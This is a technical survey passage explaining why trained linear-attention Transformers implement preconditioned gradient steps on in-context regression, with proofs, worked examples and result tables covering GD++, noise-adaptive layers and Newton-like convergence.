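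Agreement can also fail on inputs unlike the training data. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional inputs that all lay in a 10-dimensional subspace, with 40 examples per prompt. The models did well on new prompts from the subspace but failed when the inputs had components outside it, where least squares works as well as before. Even inside the subspace, their error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. This is consistent with the earlier agreement to within 0.01, because least squares has almost no error on noiseless data, so a model can agree with it that closely and still have a much larger error.

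Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these models generalise. Their argument against least squares is strong, but their argument against gradient descent holds only if the step treats all directions alike. If a linear layer were trained on the same restricted inputs, the part of A that acts outside the subspace would not affect the loss and would stay near its starting values. The layer would fail the test just as badly, even though its formula would still be an exact preconditioned gradient step.

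A match in the weights avoids this weakness, because if P and Q equal the construction up to the exchange of scale, the two layers agree on every possible prompt, including untested ones. The method works only when a network's equivalent weight settings are known and few, as they are for one linear layer but not for a 16-layer softmax Transformer.

The trained weights determine the layer's formula, but the formula can be interpreted in several ways. The prediction (η/N) Σ y_i (x_iᵀx_q) is a gradient step from zero, and it is also the value that a fast-weight memory returns for the query. Von Oswald and colleagues note that it can also be read as kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts with a sum of the known labels, each weighted by the similarity between its input and the new one. They argue that this third reading is limited to a single layer, since several layers can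 keep revising the labels and so take several steps. The gradient-descent reading therefore adds explanatory value only in deeper networks, where von Oswald and colleagues found that trained layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps and behaved like a variant they named GD++.

### Inputs and labels in separate tokens

Proposition 1 assumes that every token contains both an input and its label. In text, a question and its answer occupy different positions, so von Oswald and colleagues also tried a format with alternating tokens, x_j and then (0, y_j), each with an added code for its position. They prove in Proposition 3 that one attention layer can restore the original format. The layer uses attention scores that depend only on the position codes to select the next token, then copies that token's label into the current one.

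They trained two-layer networks on this format. The loss fell to that of one gradient step, not two, and training took about ten times as long. Before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became strongly sensitive to the next token but stayed insensitive to the others. They interpret this as copying in the first layer, followed by a gradient step in the second. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of a loss and some derivatives, and they call the findings preliminary.

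Training failed with two linear layers, so the first layer had to use a softmax. Proposition 3 also covers linear attention, so suitable linear weights exist, but training did not reach them. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) identifies two gaps between the simplified studies and standard Transformers. The architectures differ, and a model that can express an algorithm may still not learn it from data, as happened here. The experiment also implies that the linear layer's one-step result depends on inputs already being paired with labels, either by a person or by an earlier layer.

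### The wider hypothesis and mesa-optimisers

From these results, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised more generally that a Transformer trained on autoregressive tasks, predicting each token from those before it, learns in context by gradient-based optimisation of a loss that it constructs from the context. They expected their linear results to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and allowed that gradient descent may be one of several mechanisms. Their experiments used small models and simple regression problems without label noise, and the extension to language models remained a conjecture. Softmax attention and layer normalisation both worsened the match with gradient descent.

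They also described their trained Transformers as mesa-optimisers. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) and means a learned model that itself runs an optimiser. The training procedure is the base optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with safety, because a mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the training objective, and the difference may show only on unfamiliar inputs. In the regression task, the mesa-optimiser's objective would be the squared error on the context, while training minimises the error on the query across many prompts.

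A single linear layer probably should not be called an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. They argue that whether a system fits this definition depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimiser. Von Oswald and colleagues examined the structure of a single layer and found a fixed formula, (η/N) sᵀx_q, which does not compare candidates or evaluate a loss. A stack of layers comes closer to the definition, because its label slots hold the current errors and each layer can reduce them further.

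## Proof that one preconditioned step is the best the layer can do (2023)

The experiments of 2022 showed that training leads to one gradient step, but they left open whether other weights, perhaps ones that also use p and b, could have a lower loss. By July 2023, three groups had independently ruled this out for Gaussian data. No setting of P and Q gives a lower average loss over prompts than a single gradient step from zero with the right step size, or with the right preconditioner if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

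### Three versions of the theorem

Ahn and colleagues came first, followed shortly by Zhang and colleagues and Mahankali and colleagues. The three groups' assumptions differ mainly in the distribution of the hidden rule w and in the label noise.

| | Inputs | Hidden rule w | Label noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Gaussian, any covariance | Standard Gaussian | None | One preconditioned step is a global minimum |
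| Zhang and colleagues | Gaussian, any covariance | Standard Gaussian | None | Training converges to that minimum from suitable starting weights |
| Mahankali and colleagues, first theorem | Standard Gaussian | Standard Gaussian | Gaussian | Every global minimum makes the predictions of one plain step |
| Mahankali and colleagues, second theorem | Gaussian, covariance Λ | Gaussian, covariance Λ⁻¹ | Gaussian | The same, with preconditioner Λ⁻¹ |

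A global minimum is a setting of the weights that gives the lowest possible loss. The loss here is averaged over an unlimited supply of prompts, each with N examples. It is not convex in P and Q because the prediction contains products of their entries, so the gradient could be zero at weights that are still a poor solution.

Ahn and colleagues get around this by minimizing over a larger set of matrices. For standard Gaussian inputs, the loss splits into d parts, one for each entry of the query input. The j-th part depends on the weights only through the matrix of products between entries of the last row of P and entries of the j-th column of Q. If this matrix is allowed to be arbitrary, the j-th part is a convex quadratic function of it, and its minimum is easy to find. A matrix with only one non-zero entry attains this minimum. A single choice of P and Q produces all d of these minimizing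 matrices, so no other choice can have a lower loss.

### The proof by comparison with ridge regression

Mahankali and colleagues' proof shows more clearly why the best the layer can do is a gradient step. It treats the layer as approximating ridge regression. Let v be the weight vector that the layer in effect fits to a context, and let ŵ be the ridge solution with penalty σ², which is the best estimate when the noise has variance σ².

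1. For any setting of the layer's weights, the loss equals a constant plus the average of ‖v − ŵ‖². The constant is the error of ridge regression itself. The two errors simply add up because ŵ is the average of w given the context, so what it gets wrong is uncorrelated with anything computed from the context.
2. The loss would be lowest if v were equal to ŵ, but that requires the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I, which the layer cannot compute. The problem is therefore to find the v within the layer's reach that is closest to ŵ on average.
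3. The layer's fitted weights are v = (1/N)[(cAᵀ + b pᵀ)s + AᵀM p + cY b]. The last two terms do not change if every label changes sign, whereas ŵ does change sign. Since a prompt and its sign-flipped copy are equally likely, these terms are uncorrelated with ŵ and cannot bring v any closer to it.
4. That leaves a matrix times s. The data look the same after any rotation of the inputs, so the average of s ŵᵀ must be a multiple of the identity, and so must the average of s sᵀ. It follows that for one number a, the difference ŵ − as is uncorrelated with every v that the layer can produce.
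5. The average of ‖v − ŵ‖² is therefore the average of ‖v − as‖² plus another constant. The layer can produce v = as exactly, and this is a gradient step from zero.

The number a is the average of ŵᵀs divided by the average of sᵀs. It includes the factor 1/N, so in the earlier notation a = η/N.

The fifth step also shows that the best function is unique, even though the weights are not, as Mahankali and colleagues point out in the conference version of their paper. With two or more input dimensions, a short calculation shows that v = as can hold for every context only if p and b are both zero. The simple form sᵀA x_q / N therefore follows from the theorem and needs no extra assumption, and the only remaining freedom is the exchange of scale between P and Q. With one-dimensional inputs, however, a layer with A and c both zero can make the same predictions through p and b alone.

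### The coefficient

To find a, start without noise. Then s = Mw, where M = Σ x_i x_iᵀ, and the fitted weights are aMw. Because the query input is standard Gaussian, the loss is the average of ‖aMw − w‖². Averaging over w turns this into a trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries):

E tr(aM − I)² = d − 2a E tr M + a² E tr M².

The trace of M is the sum of N squared lengths, each of which averages d, so E tr M = Nd. The trace of M² is the sum of (x_iᵀx_j)² over all pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself. The N(N − 1) pairs of different examples contribute d each on average. The other N terms are ‖x_i‖⁴, which averages d(d + 2) because the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3. Adding these gives Nd(N + d + 1), so the loss is

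d(1 − 2aN + a²N(N + d + 1)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = 1/(N + d + 1), with a remaining error of d(d + 1)/(N + d + 1).

If M were always N times the identity, a = 1/N would recover w perfectly. In a real context M fluctuates around that value, and the extra d + 1 in the denominator shrinks the estimate to allow for this. In the running example, with N = 3 and d = 2, the formula gives a = 1/6, so the step size η = 1/2 used for the constructed layer was the best one for standard Gaussian inputs.

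For N = 20 and d = 10, a = 1/31 and the error is 110/31, or about 3.5. A layer that always predicts zero has an error of 10, and least squares has an error of zero. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their layers with N = d = 10, where the best step leaves 11/21 of the label variance unexplained. They would have seen about half unexplained with uniform inputs, which have a smaller fourth moment.

Noise with variance σ² adds Σ ε_i x_i to s, where ε_i is the noise in label i. This raises the average of ‖s‖² by σ²Nd and does not affect the other terms. The results become

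a = 1/(N + d + 1 + σ²), with a remaining error of d(d + 1 + σ²)/(N + d + 1 + σ²).

The table compares this step with the textbook estimators for N = 20 and d = 10. Errors are measured against the noiseless answer wᵀx_q. The ridge figures for noisy labels are approximations from random-matrix theory.

| Noise variance | a | Error of one step | Error of ridge regression, best penalty | Error of least squares |
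|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/31 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/32 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1/41 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 11.1 |

How much the layer loses by not inverting a matrix therefore depends on the noise. With clean labels, the loss is severe. When the noise is as strong as the signal, as in the last row, one step is nearly as good as the best possible method and much better than least squares. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) conclude in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that the trained layer comes close to optimally tuned ridge regression when test contexts are about as long as training contexts. For these inputs, that holds only in the noisier cases.

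### Unequal input variances

Now let the inputs have covariance matrix Λ while w remains standard Gaussian, as Ahn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume. The fitted weights are Aᵀs/N, and choosing A is itself a regression problem, in which the data points are prompts and the aim is to predict w from s/N. The usual solution multiplies the average of w sᵀ by the inverse of the average of s sᵀ. For Gaussian inputs without noise, these averages are

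E[w sᵀ] = NΛ and E[s sᵀ] = N(N + 1)Λ² + N tr(Λ)Λ.

Dividing one by the other and restoring the factor N gives A = Γ⁻¹, where

Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + tr(Λ)I/N,

and the prediction is ŷ = x_qᵀΓ⁻¹s/N. Both groups arrive at this formula. If Λ is the identity, its trace is d and Γ is (N + d + 1)/N times the identity, so the prediction is sᵀx_q/(N + d + 1), as before. Wu and colleagues add label noise, which changes tr(Λ) to tr(Λ) + σ².

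The formula closely resembles ridge regression, which can be written as (M/N + σ²I/N)⁻¹s/N. The layer replaces M/N, the second-moment matrix measured in the context, with (1 + 1/N)Λ, and its penalty is larger by tr(Λ)/N. Ahn and colleagues also describe the trace term as a regulariser that matters most when the context is short and the inputs have high variance. The term compensates for the stored Λ never exactly matching the inputs in a given context.

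For example, if two input entries have variances 4 and 1, and N = 20, then Γ has diagonal entries 4.45 and 1.3. On average, the preconditioned step recovers 90% (4/4.45) of the true first weight and 77% (1/1.3) of the second. The best plain step, which uses one step size for both directions, recovers 94% of the first but only 23% of the second. Its error is 1.01, compared with 0.64 for the preconditioned step and 5 for predicting zero. Even as the context length goes to infinity, the best plain step still has an error of 0.55.

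In Mahankali and colleagues' second theorem, w has covariance Λ⁻¹, so every direction contributes equally to the labels however much the inputs vary along it. Multiplying the inputs by Λ^(−1/2) then turns the problem into the standard Gaussian one, and the best preconditioner is exactly a scalar multiple of Λ⁻¹, with no trace term. When w is standard Gaussian instead, directions with little input variance have little effect on the labels. The components of w along those directions are harder to estimate, and the trace term shrinks them more. The learned matrix therefore depends on the distributions of both tasks and inputs.

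As N grows, the 1/N terms disappear and Γ approaches Λ. Since s/N approaches Λw, the prediction approaches the right answer, wᵀx_q, but it does so slowly. For standard Gaussian inputs with d = 10, it takes N = 1,089 examples for the error to fall to 1% of the label variance, whereas noiseless least squares needs ten.

Longer test contexts cannot make up for short training contexts either. Zhang and colleagues derive the exact error for a layer trained on contexts of N examples and tested on contexts of m examples. One part of the error is proportional to 1/m, while another is roughly proportional to 1/N² and does not depend on m. With standard Gaussian inputs, d = 10 and N = 20, the error is 1.26 + 45.8/m. Even an unlimited test context leaves an error of 1.26, because the matrix still shrinks the estimate by the amount that suited 20 examples.

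### Other names for the same formula

The theorems establish the formula but don't single out one interpretation of it. "One step of preconditioned gradient descent" is a correct description, but the formula can also be read as a fast-weight memory or as kernel smoothing, just as the plain step can.

The memory reading, which *Depth Memory* (2026) also adopts, describes a form of Hebbian association, in which a connection between two units changes by the product of their activities. In this reading, Γ⁻¹ transforms the query before the memory returns a value for it.

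Viewed as a kernel smoother, the layer now multiplies each label by the similarity x_iᵀΓ⁻¹x_q/N. The name "kernel smoother" fits more loosely. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) identifies softmax attention with Nadaraya–Watson regression, a smoother that divides the similarities by their total, and classes linear attention as parametric regression. The linear layer doesn't do that division, so its weights need not add up to one. If every label in a context is 5, a Nadaraya–Watson smoother predicts 5 for any query, but the linear layer generally does not.

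A fourth reading is least squares with the covariance measured in the context, M/N, replaced by one stored during training. *Test-time regression* (2025) derives linear attention from least squares by ignoring the covariance of the keys, and concludes that the result is an optimal linear memory only if the keys are orthonormal (mutually orthogonal and of length one). *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes it as a linear model fitted with a "whitened design matrix approximation", meaning that the fit treats the keys as uncorrelated and equally variable. Both papers describe the recurrence for given keys. In a trained layer, the key and query matrices can do approximate whitening, because their product includes Γ⁻¹. Wu and colleagues call the formula a regularised Newton step, which is nearly the same idea, since a full Newton step from zero would use the inverse of M/N and give the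 least-squares solution.

These names all describe the same function of the prompt, so no test on a single trained layer can distinguish between them. Doing so requires changing something other than the prompt.

When the layer is retrained on different data, the gradient-descent reading does not predict the new matrix A, because almost any matrix counts as a preconditioner. The stored-covariance reading correctly predicts that A will roughly follow the inverse of the new input covariance, but it does not by itself explain the trace term or why A also depends on N and the noise. The regression of w on s accounts for all of these, so "the best linear estimate of the rule from the label-input sum" is probably the most informative description, although it does not specify an algorithm.

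A second step would distinguish gradient descent from Hebbian association, because gradient descent would subtract the first step's predictions from the labels, whereas a Hebbian memory would add the same products again.

A single step from zero is also consistent with more than one loss, because any loss whose derivative at a prediction of zero is proportional to the label gives the same direction. With labels of 1 and −1, for example, the logistic loss used for classification has a derivative of −y_i/2 there, so the layer's formula is a gradient step on logistic loss as well as on squared error.

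The smoother describes the layer better than gradient descent does when negative attention scores are replaced with zero (the ReLU function). Ahn and colleagues also analysed this layer, for standard Gaussian data and with the last row of Q set to zero. The best A is again a multiple of the identity, and a becomes 1/((N − 1)/2 + d + 2), which is 1/21.5 for N = 20 and d = 10. The prediction is still a sum of labels weighted by similarity, but it is no longer linear in the query, so it cannot come from a gradient step on a linear model of the inputs. The weight matrices of the two layers differ only in scale, so the form of A alone is not evidence of gradient descent.

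The distinction between a stored and a measured covariance is the easiest to test. Zhang and colleagues point out that least squares adjusts to rescaled test inputs. The trained layer in von Oswald and colleagues' experiment did not, which rules out ordinary least squares as a description of the layer. Both the gradient-descent and the stored-covariance readings predict this result.

### Nonlinear targets

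The theorems so far assume that the labels depend linearly on the inputs. Mahankali and colleagues also analyzed training the layer on labels y = f(x) plus noise, with a new nonlinear function f for every prompt. The distribution of f must stay the same when the inputs are rotated, and f and −f must be equally likely. A neural network of any depth meets both conditions if its first and last layers have random standard Gaussian weights.

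The best layer still takes one gradient step on the squared error of a *linear* model, and only the step size may differ. This holds because the proof for linear tasks relied on the same two symmetries. Mahankali and colleagues infer that the input distribution affects the learned algorithm more than the relation between inputs and labels does. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the labels.

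This result establishes the form of the best predictor but does not guarantee that it predicts well. Suppose that f(x) is (wᵀx)² or −(wᵀx)² with equal probability. Both symmetries hold, but for Gaussian inputs a squared function is uncorrelated with every linear function of x. The best step size is therefore zero, which still technically counts as a gradient step, but the layer predicts zero for every query.

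In October 2026, Letey and colleagues made this more precise for labels of the form y = f(wᵀx) plus noise. They scale the data so that z = wᵀx is approximately standard Gaussian, and expand f in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under that distribution. The linear term is rz, where r is the average of z f(z). In the high-dimensional limit, the layer's error is the same as on a linear task with the rule multiplied by r and extra label noise of variance E[f(z)²] − r².

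Working out these averages for a few functions shows how much of each one the layer can use.

| f(z) | r | E[f(z)²] | Learnable part, r² | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin z | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| tanh z | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| z³ | 3 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| z² | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The linear part of f, which r describes, is the best straight-line fit over the whole Gaussian distribution, not the slope at zero. The cubic function is flat at zero, yet 60% of its mean square is linear in this sense. Sine and tanh, the two functions in Letey and colleagues' simulations, are close to straight lines over most of that distribution, so they are mild tests. The tanh simulation used label noise of variance 0.1, for which the lowest reachable error in theory is about 0.13.

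When r is zero, a layer trained on a finite set of prompts does worse than always predicting zero, because it fits coincidences in those prompts. Letey and colleagues fit the reduced layer (with p = 0) to n training prompts. For n larger than d², its error is the total noise variance multiplied by n/(n − d²). With n = 2d², this is twice the error of always predicting zero. As n falls toward d², where there are about as many prompts as trainable weights, the error grows without limit.

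Mahankali and colleagues' theorem holds for any N and d and covers all of the layer's weights, but it does not give the size of the step or the error. Letey and colleagues give the error explicitly, assuming p = 0 and a high-dimensional limit in which the context length grows in proportion to d and the number of training prompts in proportion to d². Zhang and colleagues study a layer trained on linear tasks and tested on nonlinear labels. When contexts are long in both training and testing, its predictions approach those of the best linear predictor for the new data. Doing better than that predictor requires some nonlinearity outside the layer, and Letey and colleagues cite concurrent work by Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, who add a nonlinear read-out to linear attention for this purpose.

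## Stacked layers and the coefficients each one learns (2022 to 2025)

In a stack of linear layers, each layer receives the previous layer's output tokens. If every layer follows the one-step construction, the label slots hold the residuals from the earlier steps, and K layers take K gradient steps. Trained stacks reach a lower loss than these K steps do because they also learn to change the inputs.

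### GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues first saw this in a network that applied the same layer twice. Its loss was lower than that of two gradient steps with a tuned step size, and during training its fitted weights moved away from those of gradient descent. One extra number, γ, accounted for the difference. Besides taking the gradient step, each layer transforms the inputs:

x_j becomes (I − γM)x_j, with M = Σ x_i x_iᵀ over the context.

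They named this combination GD++. It needs only one change to the one-step construction, which is that the upper-left block of P becomes −γI instead of zero. (In this section the coefficients absorb the factor 1/N, so step sizes multiply sums, not averages.)

The transformation helps because gradient descent is slow when the eigenvalues of M differ widely. The step has to be small enough for the direction with the largest eigenvalue, which makes it too small for the others. The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, measures this spread. Transforming the inputs turns each eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)², which barely changes small eigenvalues and shrinks large ones. With 25 examples per prompt, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 over 10,000 tasks, and the trained layer had γ = 0.099. This γ puts the transformed eigenvalues between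 about 0.095 and 1.5, so the ratio across all tasks falls from 80 to 16.

GD++ with fitted η and γ matched the trained two-layer network's loss and weights. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged, as in the single-layer experiment.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained five layers with separate weights. GD++ now needed its own η and γ in every layer, ten numbers in all. With these it again matched the trained network almost perfectly, though less closely on inputs far from the training range. But averaging the weights raised the loss, except for some random seeds. They had corrected only for the exchange of scale between P and Q within a layer. They suggested that scalings also interact across layers, and left a better correction to future work.

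Averaging can fail for a simpler reason, even between two networks that compute the same function. In plain gradient descent on a squared error, the order of the step sizes does not affect the final weights. In the running example, M has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and steps of 1/3 and 1, in either order, reach the true rule (2, −1) exactly. Averaging the two orders layer by layer gives two steps of 2/3, which end at (4/3, −4/3). The failed test is therefore not evidence against GD++, but it means that the evidence for GD++ in five layers is matching predictions, not matching weights.

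### Global minima and critical points

The proof that one preconditioned step is optimal for a single layer covers every setting of P and Q. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues restrict the weights in advance. In their basic family, P is zero except for its bottom-right entry, and Q is zero except for its d × d block A. A stack of L such layers performs exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, each with its own A. A larger family also allows the d × d input block of P to vary, so layers can transform the inputs.

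| Layers | Gaussian data | Free weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Inputs and rule both standard | A, symmetric | Some pair of diagonal matrices A is a global minimum within this family |
| Any number | Input covariance Λ, rule covariance Λ⁻¹ | A | Multiples of Λ⁻¹ include critical points |
| Any number | Input covariance Λ, rule covariance Λ⁻¹ | A and the input block of P | Multiples of Λ⁻¹ for A, with multiples of the identity for the input block, include critical points |

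Only the first of these results concerns a global minimum, and it does not rule out better weights outside the family. A critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero, need not be a minimum, and Ahn and colleagues show that the loss can have several critical points. Strictly, they prove that these sets contain weights with arbitrarily small gradients, not that any of them has a gradient of exactly zero. When Λ is the identity, the last row of the table describes GD++.

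Their experiments suggest that these critical points are good solutions. They trained three layers on five-dimensional inputs whose covariance had eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, in random directions for each run. Every A approached a multiple of Λ⁻¹, and the loss approached zero. When the input blocks could vary too, they approached multiples of the identity, and A grew from layer to layer. The network took small steps in the early layers and large ones in the later layers, once the inputs were better conditioned. However, training adjusted only the weights that the theorem leaves free, so these runs do not show where unrestricted training would end up. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) still described the global minimum for several layers as an open problem.

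### Four coefficients per layer

GD++ leaves out some of what a layer can do. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, studied layers in which P and Q are diagonal but otherwise free. Since the input coordinates are interchangeable in their task, each matrix needs just two numbers: p_x and q_x for the input entries, p_y and q_y for the label entry. (The off-diagonal blocks p and b from the one-layer formula are zero here.)

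The derivation again uses the matrix G, made up of the second moments M, the label-input sum s and the sum of squared labels Y. A layer multiplies every token, including the query, by the same matrix T = I + PGQ. For diagonal P and Q,

PGQ = [[p_x q_x M, p_x q_y s], [p_y q_x sᵀ, p_y q_y Y]],

and the update of token j is

x_j becomes x_j + p_x q_x M x_j + p_x q_y y_j s,

y_j becomes y_j + p_y q_x sᵀx_j + p_y q_y Y y_j.

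The next layer does the same with its own coefficients and with M, s and Y updated for the new tokens. This update doesn't require going through the tokens individually, because the new G is TGTᵀ. The stack's prediction therefore depends on the context only through the original M, s and Y, however many layers there are. This also holds for full matrices, provided the sums leave out the query token.

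| Coefficient | Carries | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| p_x q_x | M into the inputs | Curvature correction, equal to −γ in GD++ |
| p_y q_x | s into the labels | Gradient step |
| p_y q_y | Y into the labels | Multiplies every label by 1 + p_y q_y Y |
| p_x q_y | s into the inputs, in proportion to each label | Mixes labels into the inputs, which changes later steps |

GD++ is the special case q_y = 0. In the first layer, neither q_y term changes the query token, because that token's label slot is still zero. The terms therefore do not improve a single-layer model.

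Label rescaling is useful when the noise varies between prompts. Ridge regression shrinks the estimated weights more when the labels are noisier. Noise increases Y, so a negative p_y q_y has a similar effect.

Input-label mixing can do this too, but it takes two layers. Suppose that the only nonzero coefficient in the first layer is p_x q_y = μ, and that the second layer takes a gradient step. The second layer's label-input sum is then

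Σ y_i(x_i + μ y_i s) = (1 + μY)s,

while the query input is unchanged. The first layer has in effect multiplied the second layer's step size by 1 + μY. In the running example Y = 6, so μ = −1/12 halves the step. Vladymyrov and colleagues use an approximation and obtain a similar factor with the squared residuals of least squares in place of Y. The exact factor is a cruder measure of noise, because Y also grows with the size of the hidden rule. In later layers Y comes from labels that earlier steps have already reduced, so more of it is noise.

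A single head cannot set the four coefficients independently, since (p_x q_x)(p_y q_y) always equals (p_x q_y)(p_y q_x). For example, it cannot combine curvature correction and label rescaling without also making the other two coefficients nonzero. The products from several heads add together, and two heads are enough to produce any four values.

Vladymyrov and colleagues compare the full recursion to gradient descent with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. After several layers, a context input has the form Hx_i + y_i u, for some matrix H and vector u. The vector u accumulates the label-input sums of successive layers, much as momentum accumulates gradients. It then adds a term to the next gradient step that is proportional to the squared residuals of the least-squares fit. This term vanishes when the labels are noiseless, so the comparison to momentum is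 only loose.

The network's output stays linear in the query however many layers it has. After each layer, the query's label slot equals −wᵀx_q for some vector w that depends only on the context. Vladymyrov and colleagues use this to prove that with linear labels and long contexts, the label slots cannot resemble even the square of one input entry.

### Two layers on the running example

Let the first layer have p_x q_x = p_y q_x = −1/6 and q_y = 0. This is the earlier one-step construction plus a curvature correction with γ = 1/6.

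| | Input before | Input after | Label slot before | Label slot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (1, 0) | (2/3, −1/6) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Example 2 | (0, 1) | (−1/6, 2/3) | −1 | −1 |
| Example 3 | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Query | (1, −1) | (5/6, −5/6) | 0 | −0.5 |

The eigenvalues of M change from 3 and 1 to 0.75 and 0.69, so one step size now suits both directions. The new label-input sum is (17/12, −2/3), and its product with the query input is 1.74. If the second layer has p_y q_x = −1.4, the query's slot becomes −0.5 − 1.4 · 1.74 = −2.93. The read-out flips the sign, so the prediction is 2.93, and the true answer is 3. For the original inputs, the fitted weights are (1.98, −0.95).

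Without the curvature correction, the eigenvalues at the second step would still be 3 and 1. The usual compromise is a step size of 2/(3 + 1) = 1/2, which gives weights of (1.5, −0.25) and a prediction of 1.75.

Adding label rescaling to the second layer, with p_y q_y = −0.02, would multiply the query's −0.5 by 0.93 and lower the prediction to 2.90. The rescaling is a disadvantage here because these labels have no noise to guard against.

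### Unknown noise levels

Vladymyrov and colleagues tested the extra coefficients on prompts with N = 20 and d = 10, where the noise level σ was constant within a prompt but varied between prompts. They trained stacks of one to seven single-head layers, with full matrices, diagonal matrices or the GD++ restriction, and kept the best of five runs. They scored each stack by how much its loss exceeded that of ridge regression given each prompt's σ.

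All three baselines use ridge regression with an exact matrix inverse. The first uses a single tuned penalty. The second estimates σ² for each prompt from the least-squares residuals, and the third also tunes a cap and a multiplier for that estimate.

| Method | No noise | σ uniform from 0 to 5 | σ = 1 or 3 | σ = 1, 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, GD++ | 1.768 | 0.907 | 1.007 | 0.819 |
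| One layer, diagonal | 1.767 | 0.906 | 1.007 | 0.819 |
| One layer, full | 1.768 | 0.907 | 1.008 | 0.820 |
| Three layers, GD++ | 0.019 | 0.344 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Three layers, diagonal | 0.013 | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.119 |
| Three layers, full | 0.012 | 0.117 | 0.076 | 0.113 |
| Seven layers, GD++ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.344 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Seven layers, diagonal | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
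| Seven layers, full | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Ridge, one penalty | 0 | 0.365 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Ridge, estimated noise | 0 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Ridge, estimated and tuned | 0 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.054 |

The three kinds of single layer perform equally well, as the one-layer theory predicts. Each scores 1.77 without noise, which is half the 3.55 that the formula for one optimal step gives, so the scores are apparently half the squared error.

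When the noise level varies, GD++ stops improving after about three layers, at roughly the level of ridge regression with one penalty. It stops there because its prediction is linear in the labels when q_y = 0, so it cannot adjust to how noisy they look. The best predictor that is linear in the labels is ridge regression with the penalty set to the average of σ². GD++ should therefore not beat a well-tuned single penalty, yet it scores 0.344 against 0.365 in one column. This suggests that differences of about 0.02 may come from tuning or sampling, so the diagonal network's 0.047 and the strongest baseline's 0.049 are best treated as a tie.

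A tie is still impressive for a network that cannot invert a matrix. Vladymyrov and colleagues report that an iterative version of the noise-estimating baseline needed about 100 gradient steps to converge. But the networks trained on the exact noise distribution used in the test, while the strongest baseline had only two extra numbers to tune, so the result does not establish that the networks learned a better general-purpose algorithm.

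The full and diagonal networks perform almost equally well when the noise is uniform. Full matrices include diagonal ones as a special case, so their best possible loss cannot be higher. But with four layers and σ up to 5, the full network had a loss of 0.065 and the diagonal one 0.059, so training evidently had not found the best full weights. The full network did better when σ was either 1 or 3, but the diagonal one did better at noise levels absent from training. Vladymyrov and colleagues plot an example in which the trained full matrices are mostly diagonal, possibly with a low-rank part, but they suspect that the two kinds of network are not equivalent.

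One of their theorems helps explain how a network can fit the training noise levels and fail at others. If σ takes two values, the context is very long and the inputs have variance 1/N, two layers can match the best ridge regression. The first layer takes a gradient step and the second rescales the labels. The best ridge regression multiplies s by 1/(1 + σ²), but these layers multiply it by a linear function of σ². For σ = 1 and σ = 3, the function 0.55 − 0.05σ² gives the correct factors, 0.5 and 0.1. At σ = 2 it gives 0.35 instead of 0.2, and at σ = 5 it gives a negative factor.

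### Newton's method or gradient descent

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* argues that deep Transformers do not learn gradient descent at all. Its main comparison is with iterative Newton, which improves an estimate B of the inverse of M by the rule

B becomes 2B − BMB.

Each Newton iteration squares the error I − BM, whereas a gradient step with a fixed step size multiplies the error by a constant. Starting from an error of 0.5, five Newton iterations bring it below 10⁻⁹, while five steps that each halve the error reduce it to 0.016.

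The study used 12-layer softmax Transformers with d = 20. It matched each layer to the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, that produced the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the one before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth.

A harder test used inputs whose covariance had a condition number of 100, with eigenvectors redrawn for every prompt. The Transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it did on standard inputs, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. No fixed preconditioner can correct for directions that change with each prompt. The study does not claim that the Transformer runs Newton's method specifically.

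These results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent and against gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner. They are not evidence against GD++, because I − γM uses the second moments of the current prompt. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that GD++ can itself converge at a second-order rate. Their proof sets γ in each layer to one third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue. A condition number κ then becomes

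κ · (4/9)/(1 − 1/(3κ))².

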